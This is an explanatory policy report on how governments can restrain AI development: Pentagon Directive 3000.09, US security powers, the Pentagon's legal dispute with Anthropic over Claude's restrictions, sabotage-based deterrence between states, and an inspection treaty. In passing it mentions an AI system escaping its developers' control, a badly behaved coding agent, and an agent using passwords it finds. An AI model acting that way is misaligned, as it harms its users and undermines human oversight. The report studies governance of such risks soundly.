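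### How the Pentagon approves its own autonomous weapons

The US military has had a deployment standard for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Tests must show that such a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it should stop the attack or request instructions.

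Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* describes a further step, in which senior officials review a weapon before development and again before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first, and its head of acquisition for the second. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

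An officer who fields a weapon without this approval disobeys an order, and can lose a command or face a court martial. An engineer who skips a safety test at an AI company risks dismissal at most, unless a law also applies. The directive therefore binds subordinates more firmly than a company's policy does. The Pentagon's leaders can grant exceptions and rewrite the directive, so it binds them about as loosely as a framework binds a chief executive, although they must tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of a change.

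The latest published version dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text, though the deadline passed on 3 September.

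Part of the difficulty is deciding what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, noted that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS, a think tank, wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that finds a target and directs an attack as a weapon itself. Otherwise a system could choose every target and avoid the senior review because a person took the final step. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so a military version of Astra would not need this review before it attacked a foreign network.

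Military practice may be moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that in April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may well be true today, but it might not be true of those future systems.

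### What security powers could compel

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which set the first deadlines under the Accord, is less of an enforcement body than its name suggests. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists its leaders as Clayton, the intelligence director, who chairs it; Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

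Trump told the group to coordinate federal work on AI so that America keeps its lead and the public benefits. A presidential announcement can't give the group new legal power to stop a model, so any leverage comes from its members' other jobs. For example, Ferguson's agency can demand documents, and Michael's department can stop buying a company's products.

The voluntary testing scheme that Trump ordered in June gives security agencies a more technical role. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. A secret test is harder to train for, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer that skipped the scheme had a model it should have submitted.

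The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, allows more compulsion. The president can use it to make companies put government orders first and to demand information from them. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act to order developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act is meant to get things produced, so it is better suited to obtaining a model than to holding one back. One provision could help with restraint, though. If the president finds a threat to national defence, officials can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust suits. An agreement to train more slowly would stretch the purpose of the act, but it might be legally safer for the companies than an agreement made without government sponsorship.

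A procurement ban stops a company from selling to the government, and can stop contractors from using its products in government work, but the company can still sell the same model to everyone else. Export controls can quickly stop chips or model weights from leaving the country. In 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately, to sell its best AI chips to China. But export controls don't stop a company from using an unready model at home, and American rules generally don't cover weights that a developer has already published.

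### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its security powers against Anthropic, a developer that wanted to keep restrictions on its model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

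The first of those bans was partly a judgement about readiness. Anthropic's usage policy covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", and Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon could reply that it has its own tests of reliability. But Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would let the Pentagon waive the senior review of a weapon and then use Claude in it.

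On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

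The Pentagon's concern was reasonable. A commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and elected governments should control armed forces. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

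Two courts reached opposite results under two different laws. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The official case for the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

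On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in this case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had not meant to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

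The majority's reading matters well beyond weapons, because training is one of the main ways to repair an unready system. If the coding agent's developer trains it to stop and ask before using a password it has found, a military customer that wanted no interruptions could now argue that this safeguard makes the agent a supply chain risk. In October, seventeen former national security officials argued more broadly that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get that company excluded, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

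The ruling let the government make Anthropic's refusal expensive without forcing the company to change Claude. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

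The government was still interested in Anthropic's technology. Court papers cite news reports that the NSA began using Mythos in April. Michael, who wrote the memo, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and Stan reported that he attended its December meeting with Anthropic and the other signatories. He has both pressed a developer to loosen its restrictions and helped set deadlines for its safety controls. A developer would have reason to wonder which aim he will put first when a useful model fails a test, though he may see no conflict between them.

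### Deterrence by sabotage

A state has few legal powers over developers in other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states could restrain one another with threats, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

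If one state came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. A state that expected this would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat already exists, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want states to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough of their projects to avoid mistakes.

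A threat of this kind could reach a developer that had signed no commitments, in a country with no AI law. But a state would make the threat in response to a rival's power, not because a system wasn't ready for release. It might attack a carefully tested project because that project was about to win the AI race, and ignore a badly behaved coding agent that threatened only the customers using it.

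Deterrence also fails if a project stays hidden. Suppose, as an invented example, that a secret project needs six months and a rival has a one-in-five chance of discovering it each month. The project would finish undetected about 26% of the time (0.8^6). A city-sized power supply is hard to conceal, but a new training method inside a known data centre is much easier to hide. Attacks can also drive a project into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear programme in secret. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere, so an attack might delay a project only briefly.

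Even if a project is in plain view, there is no obvious point at which to attack it. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI research that runs without people, which companies are approaching gradually. Neither Astra's Critical rating nor the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would have been a natural trigger for an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to more powerful AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer and earlier red lines than the original proposal gave.

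Escalation is the most serious worry. Suppose a state watches 50 foreign data centres, and each has a 2% chance per year of looking like a forbidden project when it isn't one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A state that had promised to respond would have to choose between attacking a permitted project and weakening its own threat. The targeted state might not accept a strike on its data centre as limited, especially if the data centre also served its military. Sabotage might still deter some reckless projects, but it is a poor way to check routinely whether a system is ready.

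### A treaty with inspections

Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. California's law begins to apply at 10^26, a hundred times the treaty's limit.

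Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The threshold is low so that a hidden cluster of that size could do little. If each chip can perform about 10^15 calculations per second and uses 40% of that capacity, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, which would give inspectors time to find them. If a state persisted with forbidden work, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its AI facilities.

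Inspections and an agreed numerical limit on training calculations would address much of what makes plain deterrence unstable, and the Biological Weapons Convention has neither. But the treaty would be very restrictive. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many calculations as the treaty would allow, so the treaty would ban training new models of that size as well as dangerous ones. The limits would also have to fall as researchers learned to do more with less computing power.

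Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they agree to. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the two states leading the AI treaty. A coalition could bomb a secret data centre in a small country, but if either of those two broke the agreement, the others would face roughly the same risk of war as without a treaty.

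### Speed, secrecy, reach, reversibility and abuse

| | Speed | Secrecy | Reach | Reversibility | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Immediate, if the company is willing | The company chooses what to publish | Companies that join | High, since the company can resume work | The company excuses itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | Slow, unless officials waive the review | Mostly closed to the public | The Pentagon's own weapons | High before fielding, low after a weapon kills the wrong people | Leaders waive or rewrite the rules |
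| Security powers over developers | Hours or days | Tests and reasons may be secret | Mainly companies under American law | Moderate, since lost business may not return | Officials punish critics or press for fewer safeguards |
| Sabotage between states | Fast, once a state has prepared it | High for covert attacks | Any project a rival can find and reach | Low if people die or the target retaliates | A state cripples a safe rival to get ahead |
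| Treaty with inspections | Years to negotiate, then days or weeks to inspect | Inspectors see more than the public | Members, and perhaps states that refuse to join | High for the limits, low after an attack | Powerful members spy or exempt themselves |

Speed is the clearest advantage of security powers, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer can't count on a court to step in quickly when the government invokes national security. Agencies dropped Claude within hours, but Lin's ruling took six months. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. The court weighed military needs during an active conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

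Secrecy is easier to justify for enforcement by security agencies than for most company promises. A government that published exactly how it tests a model's ability to attack power stations might help attackers, and a spy who reports on a foreign project needs protection. But the public then has to trust officials much as it has to trust a developer that redacts its own risk report. If the NSA cleared an unready model because its own hackers wanted to use it, outsiders might never find out.

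Procedural rules could reduce the abuse while keeping some of the speed. The bill Anthropic has offered legislators would require officials to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model. In February, Anthropic learned from social media posts that it had been excluded. The formal letter arrived five days later, took effect at once and gave the company 30 days to appeal.
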